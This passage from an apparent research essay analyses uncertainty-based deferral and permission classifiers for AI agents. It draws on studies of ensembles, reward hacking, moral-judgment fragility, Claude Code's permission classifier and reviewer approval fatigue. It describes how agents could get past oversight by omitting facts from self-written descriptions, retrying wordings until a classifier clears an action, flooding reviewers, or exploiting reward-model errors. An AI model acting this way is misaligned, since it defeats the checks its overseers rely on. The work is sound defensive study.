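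The theorem applies to text classifiers only by analogy. It requires inputs that can grow without limit, and even images fail this condition because pixel values have a fixed range. A text classifier reads words from a fixed vocabulary, so its input can't be multiplied by α. Models like RoBERTa also use a smoother function than ReLU and rescale their internal vectors at every layer. The concern still applies, because ordinary training fits the scores where there are examples and does nothing to lower confidence as inputs become less like those examples.

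The theorem also concerns a single network. Five networks could each be confident about a strange input but predict different classes, which would make their spread large. An ensemble makes a confident error only if its members extrapolate in the same direction.

### The main ensemble experiment

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that the models in an ensemble often share errors. The experiment is dated, since its largest ensemble members had 3 billion parameters, but it separates shared from individual error unusually well. They studied reward models, not norm classifiers. Reward models are trained on human preferences to score how much people would like a response. Developers use these scores to select a language model's outputs or to train the model, and the language model can end up exploiting errors in the scores, which is called reward hacking.

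Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds. They fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data that resembled the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when choosing the best of 16 new summaries of a Reddit post, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time.

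The individual models therefore made many errors that an ensemble could average out, and averaging helped. With the largest reward models, a summary chosen by a single model beat the original language model's output 85.3 percent of the time. An ensemble of five models that shared a pretraining run but differed in fine-tuning raised this to 87.3 percent, and an ensemble of five from separate pretraining runs raised it to 90 percent. So separate fine-tuning removed about a seventh of the single model's failures, and separate pretraining removed about a third.

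A larger reward model judged these contests. It had learned from the same preference data, so it could share the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, which hadn't seen those data, as the judge. Ensembles still did better. However, when the researchers used the reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning, judging with PaLM 2 revealed more cases in which the outputs got worse as training moved them away from the starting point.

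Some errors persisted under every form of averaging. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble of separately pretrained models, the share rose to roughly 50 percent. It reached about the same level with three of the five members when each was used alone as the reward. In another task, summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much from the source. When the reward was for factual accuracy, every member produced short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that all the members scored these features highly, so their average did too. They attribute this to ensembles estimating uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimating it far from the training data, where reinforcement learning takes the outputs.

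There is reason to expect the same from norm classifiers, because their members also learn from the same or similar examples. The size of the effect may well differ, since reinforcement learning pushed the language model toward ever higher scores over many updates, whereas a norm classifier only has to clear an action once. But a cleared violation can do far more harm than an answer needlessly written as a list.

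Reward networks don't always share errors. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied a small simulated world of two rooms, where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. Their reward networks had seen few examples from the outer room and sometimes gave states there a spuriously high score. When new agents trained on a single network's scores, some earned almost no true reward. When they trained on the average of five networks' scores, every new agent did at least as well as the agent that had gathered the data. Unlike language models, which have many features in common, these networks received each location as a separate code. They therefore probably had no common features that could lead to the same error, and their spuriously high scores fell in different places.

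### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

Newer experiments repeat the pattern with different models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems from other models' judgments instead of an answer key. Using several evaluators instead of one smoothed the reward curve but did not prevent the same collapse. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising, because the model had found patterns of wrong reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed.

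Afrin and Shihab measured a milder form of selection, in which five evaluators chose among 32 candidate solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. The plain average of the five picked a correct solution for 10 percent of the problems, although about 37 percent had one among the candidates. The ensemble beat single evaluators by 2.8 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave 10.8 percent, which isn't a reliable improvement on the plain average. This would follow from the algebra if most of the remaining error were shared, but the test was weak because the model that wrote the solutions got only 3 percent of its attempts right, so there were few good candidates to find.

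Ensembles also have theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a learned reward is close enough to the true one on the starting model's outputs, improvements on the learned reward carry over to the true reward. It then derives how fast an ensemble's average converges as the ensemble grows. But averaging can only cancel errors that differ between members, so its value in practice depends on how much of their error the members share.

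Several studies have measured this for language models, and the shared part is large. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between pairs averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If ρ is the average correlation, the number of independent members that an ensemble of J is worth is

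J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.77, three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and five to hardly more. Part of this correlation may come from the events, since an outcome nobody could have foreseen counts as an error for every forecaster. But the human figures also include such surprises and suggest that this isn't the whole explanation.

More capable models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes grow more similar as capability rises, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that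 changing architecture might not reverse it.

The study closest to norms, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), gave 15 models multiple-choice questions on legal rules. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Yet for 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right.

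The majority was wrong on 15.7 percent of the questions, but every model was wrong on only 1.6 percent. In about nine out of ten of the majority's errors, at least one model had the right answer. Deferral needs only a warning, not a correct vote, so a rule that asks a human whenever any model dissents would have caught these errors. It would also have asked a human whenever the weakest model alone was wrong. The benefit would probably be smaller for an agent that chooses actions for reward, because a rule that stops every contested violation leaves only the unanimous errors for the agent to select.

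### Asking only after the mistake

Other measures of uncertainty can fail for a different reason. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) also used CoinRun levels where the coin was no longer at the right-hand end. They tested five rules that made the agent ask for help when its action probabilities indicated uncertainty. A second agent, trained on the new levels, then chose the next move.

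All five rules did better than never asking, but the agent asked late. It mostly asked at the far wall, after it had run past the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level, the situation that differed from its training. Over 1,000 levels, the agent collected the coin significantly more often when it asked at random moments than when it followed any of the five rules at the same rate of asking. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the random questions helped because they came early enough for the expert to guide the agent to the right spot.

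To find out why the agent missed the warning sign, the researchers trained separate policies on the new levels to decide when to ask for help. A policy that saw the raw image asked on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A policy that saw only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1 percent of steps with the coin and 13.4 percent without it, so it was evidently responding to something else, mostly ledges. The agent had learned to succeed by running right and seems never to have represented the coin.

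A norm classifier could have the same problem. If it could match its training labels without using information about who owned a file, its internal features may not encode ownership, and no measure computed from those features would then show doubt about ownership. The score might not change even if the description explicitly mentioned the owner.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 game and robotics environments. No method came first in more than three of them. Asking for help at random often matched or beat more elaborate rules, so a developer should compare any uncertainty-based rule with random asking before relying on it. In 15 environments, policies trained under the test conditions did better when they saw raw observations than when they saw only the agent's internal features. The experts were programs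 and the tasks involved no social norms, so these results don't show how often a norm classifier would miss a warning sign.

### Improving the classifier's doubt

Of the ways to make a classifier's uncertainty more reliable, diverse pretraining has the most direct evidence, which is the rise from 85.3 to 90 percent. It is expensive because each model needs its own pretraining run. Combining models from different companies would avoid that expense, but the forecasting study found that three companies' models made highly correlated errors. Diversity therefore lowers the rate of confident errors, but agreement between the models still doesn't prove that they are right.

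Distance-aware uncertainty makes confidence fall as an input moves away from the training examples. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, has this property. With K classes, every class gets a probability within ε of 1/K once the squared distance r² to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

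Here γ sets how quickly an example's influence fades, and A measures how strongly the stored examples can favor one class over another. With two classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, the classifier gives each class a probability between 45 and 55 percent when an input is more than about 2.2 units from every example, which would trigger a query. For ordinary networks, Hein and colleagues instead train on both real and noise images and penalize confidence on the noise. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and also lowered it on unrelated images, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

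For norms, it is hard to decide what counts as distance. Deleting a colleague's photographs and deleting temporary files are described in similar words, but people would find one much less acceptable than the other. A distance measure may treat them as similar and miss the violation, yet flag a harmless action because it uses unusual software. In the comparison by Danesh and colleagues, a detector of unfamiliar inputs did significantly worse than simple measures of the agent's own confidence in 10 of the 19 environments. Distance measures also don't help with errors caused by consistently wrong labels on familiar actions.

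New labels can correct both kinds of error if they are collected for the right cases. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained robots whose only reward came from a classifier that judged from camera images whether the task was complete. Robots can exploit such a classifier by reaching states that it wrongly judges complete. To correct these errors, the robot regularly showed a person an image and asked whether the task was done. Asking about the most uncertain images didn't work very well. Asking about the image that the classifier scored as most likely to show success worked better, because only images with high scores can be false successes.

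They compared this with a method called VICE, which treats the states the robot reaches as examples of failure, and with a combination of the two. The table gives success rates over 10 trials with a real robot.

| Task | Queries and VICE | Queries only | VICE only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
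| Placing a book on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The runs with queries needed only 25 to 75 answers each. For a norm classifier, the equivalent would be asking people about the cleared actions that the agent ranks highest, including those with very low violation scores. This is nearly the opposite of asking only when the classifier is uncertain, and it targets the errors that selection favors. But only the column for queries alone is relevant here, and its results are mixed. VICE wouldn't transfer, because treating everything the agent does as a violation would mislabel all its acceptable actions. People would also have to keep labeling actions, since the agent's choices shift each time the classifier changes.

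### Safeguards that don't rely on the score

Developers can also limit how far the agent strays from familiar behavior. In reinforcement learning, a common way is to maximize

E[reward] − λ · KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's choices have moved from those of a reference model, and λ sets the penalty for moving. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this works alongside ensembles, which gave a better trade-off between reward and drift. It leaves the reward model's errors in place, though, and it also discourages changes that would be real improvements.

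For an agent that picks from a list, the number of candidates plays a similar role. Choosing the best of n moves the agent by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 2.0 for 20 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. The agent can also choose less greedily. If the office agent picked its 20 actions at random from the 200 highest-reward cleared actions, at most 2.5 percent of its choices would be violations on average, compared with 20 percent for the top 20, but it would free less space. Staying close to familiar behavior does not prevent violations that are already routine among the people or programs the agent learned from.

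If a rule requires the agent to ask before any irreversible act, a confident score can't switch the query off. If the four violations in the earlier example were all permanent deletions, the agent would have to ask about each one, along with every harmless permanent deletion on its list. The rule doesn't cover harm from acts that somebody could in principle undo, such as giving the wrong person access to a file for an afternoon. It also requires a reliable way to tell which acts are irreversible. Danesh and colleagues cite earlier work that used reversibility labels to decide when a person should step in. A learned model that supplies those labels can also make confident errors, so a list of the software commands that permanently delete or send something is safer where one is possible. Moving files to a recoverable folder for a month instead of deleting them immediately would avoid many of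 the queries.

### Random audits

The remaining safeguard is to check a random sample of the actions that the agent took without asking. An auditor looks into each one with full information, including whose files they were. If a fraction r of the actions are violations and the auditor recognizes every violation, n checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − r)^n

For the two error rates in the earlier example, this gives the following figures.

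| Violation rate | Chance that 50 checks find one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (cleared candidates) | 26% | About 500 |
| 20% (actions carried out) | Over 99.99% | 14 |

The source of the sample therefore matters a great deal. Fifty checks on cleared candidates would probably find no violations and suggest that the classifier was working well, but the same number of checks on actions the agent carried out, collected over several months at 20 a month, would almost certainly expose the problem. If each check counts as a loss of 1 and each violation as a loss of 20, the fifty checks add up to a loss of 50, less than the loss of 80 from a single month's four violations.

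An audit that finds no violations in fifty checks rules out, at 95 percent confidence, violation rates above about 6 percent. That limit may be reassuring for routine tidying but not for permanent deletions. An inattentive auditor may also miss violations. One who recognized only 13.6 percent of them, like the overloaded reviewer in the cost calculation, would have a 75 percent chance of finding at least one in fifty checks at the 20 percent rate and a 4 percent chance at the 0.6 percent rate.

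Audits could find more errors per check by concentrating on the highest-reward actions, in line with the queries Singh and colleagues used. In the example, checking the 20 top-ranked cleared actions before the agent carried them out would find four of the five violations, whereas 20 random checks of the cleared candidates would find 0.12 on average. The random sample is still useful because it gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate and can reveal violations where nobody thought to look. Since the random sample is checked after the agent has acted, it can't bring back the photographs, but it gives developers labels for errors on which the classifiers agreed.

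## Descriptions that lower the classifier's uncertainty

In many systems, the agent writes the description that the norm classifier scores. If the office agent's summary of the photo deletion omits that a colleague owns the photographs, all five classifiers may agree on a low score. They would be right about the action as described, which sounds harmless, but the agent would still destroy the colleague's photographs. More accurate classifiers wouldn't prevent this, because they still wouldn't be told who owns the photographs.

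### When two descriptions should get the same score

The property a designer wants is invariance to description, which means that two descriptions of the same act in the same circumstances get the same score. If descriptions d₁ and d₂ state the same relevant facts, then

f(d₁) = f(d₂)

The spread of the classifiers' scores should also stay the same, since the deferral rule uses it. Reordering the sentences or switching from first to third person should make no difference.

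Adding a true and relevant fact should change the score. The score for deleting the folder should fall if the description adds that a backup exists, and rise if it adds that the folder holds a colleague's only copies. Neither change breaks invariance, because the longer description includes a fact that the shorter one lacks.

Omissions are harder to handle. Leaving out a harmful consequence should not lower the score, but no classifier can guarantee this from the text alone. If an agent deletes someone else's folder and its summary omits the owner, that summary may match, word for word, a complete summary of someone deleting their own folder. The classifier gives identical texts the same score, so it can't be right about both acts. At best, it can return an uncertain score when a fact that usually matters is missing, which would trigger a query. Designers can help by requiring every description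 to include certain entries, such as who owns the data and whether anyone can restore it, and by making the agent ask when an entry is blank, though this only covers the facts they thought to require.

### Delphi and its critics

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* describes Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million moral judgments. Its developers tried to make it both stable and sensitive to context. They trained it on the same situations in several grammatical forms, so that a change of tense or punctuation would matter less, and on actions combined with circumstances and intentions. Delphi judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing one to save a child was okay, and killing one to please a child was wrong.

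Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, report that Delphi matched crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 percent of unseen examples, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4 without worked examples. Training on actions in context helped. Accuracy was 89.7 percent with a mixture of simple and more complex examples and 87.1 percent with simple ones alone, even though the mixed training set was a seventh the size of the simple one.

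The bear examples show that Delphi's judgment can change when a relevant fact changes, but they don't test whether it stays the same when only the wording changes. The unseen examples also came from the same datasets as the training examples, so the 92.8 percent figure may not hold for summaries written by an agent with a task to finish. Delphi's developers acknowledge inconsistencies. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022), which gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires, also found some, and found that Delphi tended to mirror the moral principles of the groups its annotators came from.

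Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that such a model is "unsafe at any accuracy". They object that Delphi judges text as a stand-in for a situation, and text is often ambiguous. In one of Delphi's own examples, "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", the cheeseburger could be the weapon or something the victim has. They also object that short descriptions leave out context, and that it may be impossible to determine in advance which context a moral decision needs. They cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

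They also argue that an average of crowdworkers' opinions can't replace the debate through which people form and revise norms. This objection is weaker against an agent that refers doubtful cases to people, provided the classifier is actually uncertain when a case is ambiguous or missing context. The objection about context is more serious for deferral, because it limits what any list of required entries can achieve.

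### Doubt in scores, doubt in words and the chance of error

A deferral rule uses measured uncertainty, such as disagreement among classifiers in an ensemble. The agent may also state uncertainty in words, for example by writing that a deletion is probably fine. Both can differ from the actual chance of error, which is how often decisions in similar cases are wrong. When the summary leaves out who owns the photographs, the classifiers may agree closely and the agent may sound sure, even though the deletion is very likely a violation.

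Stated uncertainty is a poor substitute for measurement. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) analyzed five commercial language models and found calibration errors (gaps between expressed confidence and accuracy) of up to 44 percent. The correlation between confident or hedging wording and correctness ranged from perfect to negative, so confident wording sometimes accompanied wrong answers. They also cite a March 2025 test in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67 percent of the time but hedged in only 7.5 percent of its responses.

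Even a sincere hedge is hard to turn into a threshold. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean anything from a 17 to an 89 percent chance. People also hedge to be polite or to avoid blame, and language models learn from text that contains such hedges.

### Selecting a wording without meaning to

Even small effects of wording can matter if an agent tries several descriptions of the same action and acts once one of them passes. This can happen innocently, for example when the agent rewrites its summary after a refusal or drafts several plans that contain the same deletion. Suppose the scores of equivalent descriptions follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the lowest of 10 independent scores is about 1.5σ below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5σ below.

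If an action's descriptions score 0.45 on average, with σ = 0.10, the office agent should ask about it, because it acts only when the score is below 0.3.

| Descriptions tried | Average lowest score | Chance that at least one scores below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 99.9% |

The same selection effect applies to different wordings of a single action. If wordings that avoid a query earn more reward, training can make the agent use them habitually.

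The figures assume that the scores are independent. If the agent's descriptions resemble each other and their scores have a correlation of ρ, the average drop is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the lowest of 10 scores is on average about 1.1σ below the mean.

A limit on attempts also helps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a permission classifier for the company's programming agent. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user decides. If the office agent could try only three descriptions, the chance that one scored below 0.3 would be 19 percent.

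### How much phrasing changes models' judgments

The most detailed recent evidence comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. Another model then rewrote each story in 11 ways, and the four models judged the rewrites, for a total of about 129,000 judgments.

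Surface edits removed a sentence or changed or added a trivial detail. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the first or third person without the forum's jargon. Persuasive cues added a line that, for example, expressed self-criticism or reported other people's opinions. Two reviewers checked 100 rewritten stories and agreed that all preserved the central conflict. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed, and its first column gives the share of original stories that didn't get the same verdict in all three identical runs.

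| Model | Repeated runs | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasive cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat surface edits as no worse than random variation. That holds for the average, but GPT-4.1 changed its verdict nearly twice as often after a surface edit as its repeated runs would suggest. Point of view clearly matters for every model, even though it changes none of the facts.

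Some of these changes wouldn't affect a deferral rule, such as a move from blaming the narrator to blaming everyone, which still leaves the narrator at fault. Across all the edits, 12.4 percent of verdicts changed, and 58 percent of those changes, or about 7 percent of all judgments, reversed whether the narrator was to blame. But where a model had originally blamed only the narrator, a change in point of view altered the verdict 42.3 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for the other edits.

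When a model's verdict on a story varied between repeated runs, an edit to the story was more likely to change the verdict, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 in the paper's results (its abstract gives higher figures). A rule that referred unstable verdicts to a human would therefore catch some of the fragile cases, but even the highest of these correlations explains only about a quarter of the variation. Point-of-view edits made the models' explanations sound slightly more confident while making their verdicts less stable. The explanations gained at most about one confident word, or lost one hedge, per 1,200 words.

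Persuasive cues are closer to added evidence, so some response to them is reasonable. Cues that counted against the narrator moved verdicts toward blame by up to 4.3 percentage points. An agent that admits doubt in its descriptions may therefore get higher violation scores, which gives an agent trained to avoid queries a reason to omit its doubts. Self-justification backfired, increasing blame by 1.9 points.

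Verdicts also depend on how the developer asks the question. On a smaller sample, 22.8 percent of verdicts on unedited stories changed when the model was asked to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict. Moving the same instructions to the system message, where developers set a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5 percent. Removing the instructions changed 55 percent, though that figure is less reliable because another model had to infer a verdict from free-form advice. In four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, 19.4 percent of verdicts still changed across question formats. A developer who sets a cut-off under one format therefore can't assume that it works under another.

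All these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more stable. The stories also describe long quarrels in which blame is often debatable, whereas an office agent's actions are short and mostly routine. But a permission classifier may be a general language model following instructions, so it could show the same instability.

### When the added text is relevant

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether details that moral psychology has found to affect people also affect language models. They took 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule and wrote new versions that spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the suffering more vividly, or made the people affected relatives instead of strangers. Across 22 models, most of these changes made breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. Models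 that kept to the rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others.

The direction of the shift is unsurprising, since all three additions favor breaking the rule. Some shift may also be justified. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, choices moved by 8 to 12 points. But people responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to stated benefits. This matters because an agent explaining a plan will naturally mention its benefits. Even if every benefit it lists is true, the description can lower the violation score by giving harms less prominence.

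Sauter and Schirmer were able to increase or decrease this sensitivity by adjusting a model's internal activations. Decreasing it in a norm classifier might reduce the effect of one-sided descriptions, but it could also make the classifier ignore facts that should count, such as whether a backup exists.

A good test therefore needs edits that change the meaning as well as edits that preserve it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) takes moral scenarios on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated at 0.95 with people's, and changes a few words in each to alter its meaning. It predicts that these edits will move people's ratings more than the models'. A classifier that under-reacts to changes in meaning could pass every test that uses only meaning-preserving edits.

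### Judging the act instead of the agent's account

The most direct safeguard is to withhold the agent's description from the classifier. The permission classifier in Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent is about to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, its descriptions of commands, and the results of earlier commands. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user has already approved an action. The agent still writes the commands, but unlike its descriptions, they determine what happens.

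Anthropic also tried a version that included the agent's messages and the command results, and it performed worse on a small test set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The post doesn't give the size of the drop. Because the trial added both kinds of text at once, it supports withholding them together but doesn't show how much the agent's messages alone hurt performance. A version given only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

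Withholding text also deprives the classifier of context. If the user never named a particular job and the agent tries to cancel it, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. In the office example, the classifier would receive the request to free up space and the delete command, but not the folder listing that showed who owned the photographs. Anthropic partly compensates by treating anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user approves it. This would stop the deletion, but it would also stop many harmless actions that the agent could have justified. The classifier still makes mistakes, and Anthropic attributes most of them to misjudging what the user had consented to.

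Agent-written text can still reach the classifier when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions to the second then take the place of the user's messages, so whatever the first agent asked for looks authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request.

### A separate describer

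A developer can keep the context by having a separate model write the description from the command, the user's request and the state of the files. If this model gets no reward for finishing the task and never reads the agent's account, it has no incentive to make an action sound acceptable. The agent also can't choose among wordings, although it could still get a new description by changing the action slightly and trying again.

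This requires an extra model call for each action, and the describer can also omit details. It reads file contents, which exposes it to instructions planted by an attacker. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's audit, 94 percent of the 100 rewritten stories passed all the reviewers' checks, which suggests that a model can usually retell a situation faithfully. But many verdicts changed when only the point of view changed, so a describer should always use the same format, and developers should set the classifier's cut-offs using descriptions in that format.

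### Scoring several paraphrases

A developer can also have a separate model paraphrase each description, score every version and act on the highest-risk score. This protects against a wording that happens to score low, but it also gives acceptable actions more chances to score high. Suppose an acceptable action scores 0.15 on average and a violation scores 0.45, both with σ = 0.10 and independent errors. With the cut-off at 0.3, the results are as follows.

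| Rule | Acceptable action sent to a human | Violation carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One description | 7% | 7% |
| Worst of three | 19% | 0.03% |
| Average of three | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Taking the worst score nearly eliminates this kind of miss but almost triples the false alarms. Averaging reduces both errors because it cancels random variation due to wording. Sauter and Schirmer average over three forms of each question, two answer orders and ten repetitions, or 60 samples per dilemma. That is practical in a study but takes a lot of computation to repeat before every action of an agent.

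When paraphrases are equivalent, averaging their scores is therefore better unless a violation is far worse than a query. Using the worst score works better when the versions differ in substance, for example when only one mentions the owner, because an average would dilute that warning. Neither rule can recover a fact that every version omits.

### Judging a sequence as one act

Describing steps separately can also hide their combined effect. Two steps that each look routine might together destroy the only copy of a file. Anthropic tells its classifier to treat a chain of commands as one action, and to judge what a program does when the agent writes and then runs it.

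A longer record takes more time to process and may be harder to judge. Anthropic's classifier does better without the agent's messages and command results, and Anthropic suspects that shorter transcripts are one reason. If a classifier rereads the whole record before each of 50 steps, it processes 1,275 steps instead of 50, unless it can reuse earlier work. The developer also has to decide where one act ends and the next begins. Judging the whole sequence can stop the step that completes the harm, but it can't undo earlier steps that looked harmless when the agent took them.

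## Too many questions for the reviewer

Confident errors and incomplete descriptions let violations through because the agent never asks, but violations can also get through after it asks. Suppose the office agent correctly asks the user about deleting the folder of photographs, but it has already sent fifty-nine queries that day about temporary files and duplicate spreadsheets. The user may approve the deletion without reading the folder's name. Approval fatigue is this decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as the number of queries grows. It differs from automation bias, which doesn't depend on the number of queries.

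### Why scrutiny declines

One cause is depleted attention. To judge a query properly, the user has to remember what they asked for, work out what the command does and consider who else it affects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of automation research to argue that long periods of oversight wear down the abilities that oversight requires. Rest should restore some of this attention.

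Habituation is a learned response to prompts that look alike. After fifty similar prompts that all needed the same answer, the user starts to click before reading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites research showing that people pay less attention to warnings as they repeat. Rest may do little to reduce habituation, but a prompt that looks different might interrupt it.

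Reviewers can also miss real violations because they are rare, even when each query looks new. The evidence comes from experiments in which people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes work by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. A common explanation, according to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Experience doesn't remove the effect, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

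Rarity and attention may be linked. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Approving a command differs from finding a weapon in an X-ray, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but a user who has approved a hundred harmless queries in a row has a similar reason to stop paying attention.

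The number of queries can grow even when the agent isn't trying to increase it. A developer who worries about missed violations may set the classifier's cut-off too cautiously. Suppose the office agent proposes 200 actions a week, two of which are violations, and the classifier flags both at either of two settings. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the user gets about 22 queries, and 1 in 11 is a violation. At a false-alarm rate of 50 percent, the user gets about 101, and only 1 in 50 is a violation. The extra queries catch no more violations in this example. Training can also increase the number of queries when they carry no penalty.

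### A model of limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who can answer a certain number of queries before becoming less reliable. If ℓ is the number of queries so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the probability of a correct judgment is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25 queries, the reviewer is perfectly reliable at 20. Each query beyond 25 lowers reliability by 0.02, so it falls to 0.5 at 50 queries and reaches its floor of 0.2 at 65.

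Turan applied this curve to 125 actions typical of coding agents, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the simulation varied the score above which an action went to the reviewer. Turan had labeled 83 of the actions as dangerous, meaning they needed a person's approval or an outright block. A dangerous action could get through if the guard let it run without review or if the overloaded reviewer approved it.

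| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when everything is referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the guard does best when it refers 80 of the 125 actions (64 percent). About 35 of the 83 dangerous actions then get through, compared with about 47 when it refers all 125 actions. The guard rates the other 45 as the safest, so referring them catches few dangerous actions, and each referral makes the reviewer less reliable on every later query until reliability reaches its floor.

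This is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, and no human reviewer took part. Turan acknowledges that the best rate is below 100 percent largely because of the curve's shape. The curve also ignores the effect of rest and assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. The labels were one person's judgments. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three different reviewers, the pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, a far higher share than in an ordinary day's work. With fewer dangerous actions, a guard that ranked actions well could probably refer a much smaller share.

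The best policy also depends on the details of the curve. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several approval policies for office-style agents, and their ranking changed with the assumed strength of fatigue, so developers shouldn't copy the 64 percent figure. Turan also simulated deliberate flooding, in which an attacker tires the reviewer with many harmless queries. In that simulation, referring fewer routine actions delayed the harm but didn't prevent it.

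### What human reviewers did

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest direct measurement and explains why the company moved its programming agent away from asking users to approve each action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. They worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

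Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. Sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 11.5 and 15.7 percent. About 17 percent of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 percent of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Under the earlier rule, which treats a violation as 20 times as bad as a query, asking a reviewer who catches 17 percent of violations is worthwhile only when the risk of a violation is above 29 percent. If the reviewer catches only 5 percent, asking is never worthwhile.

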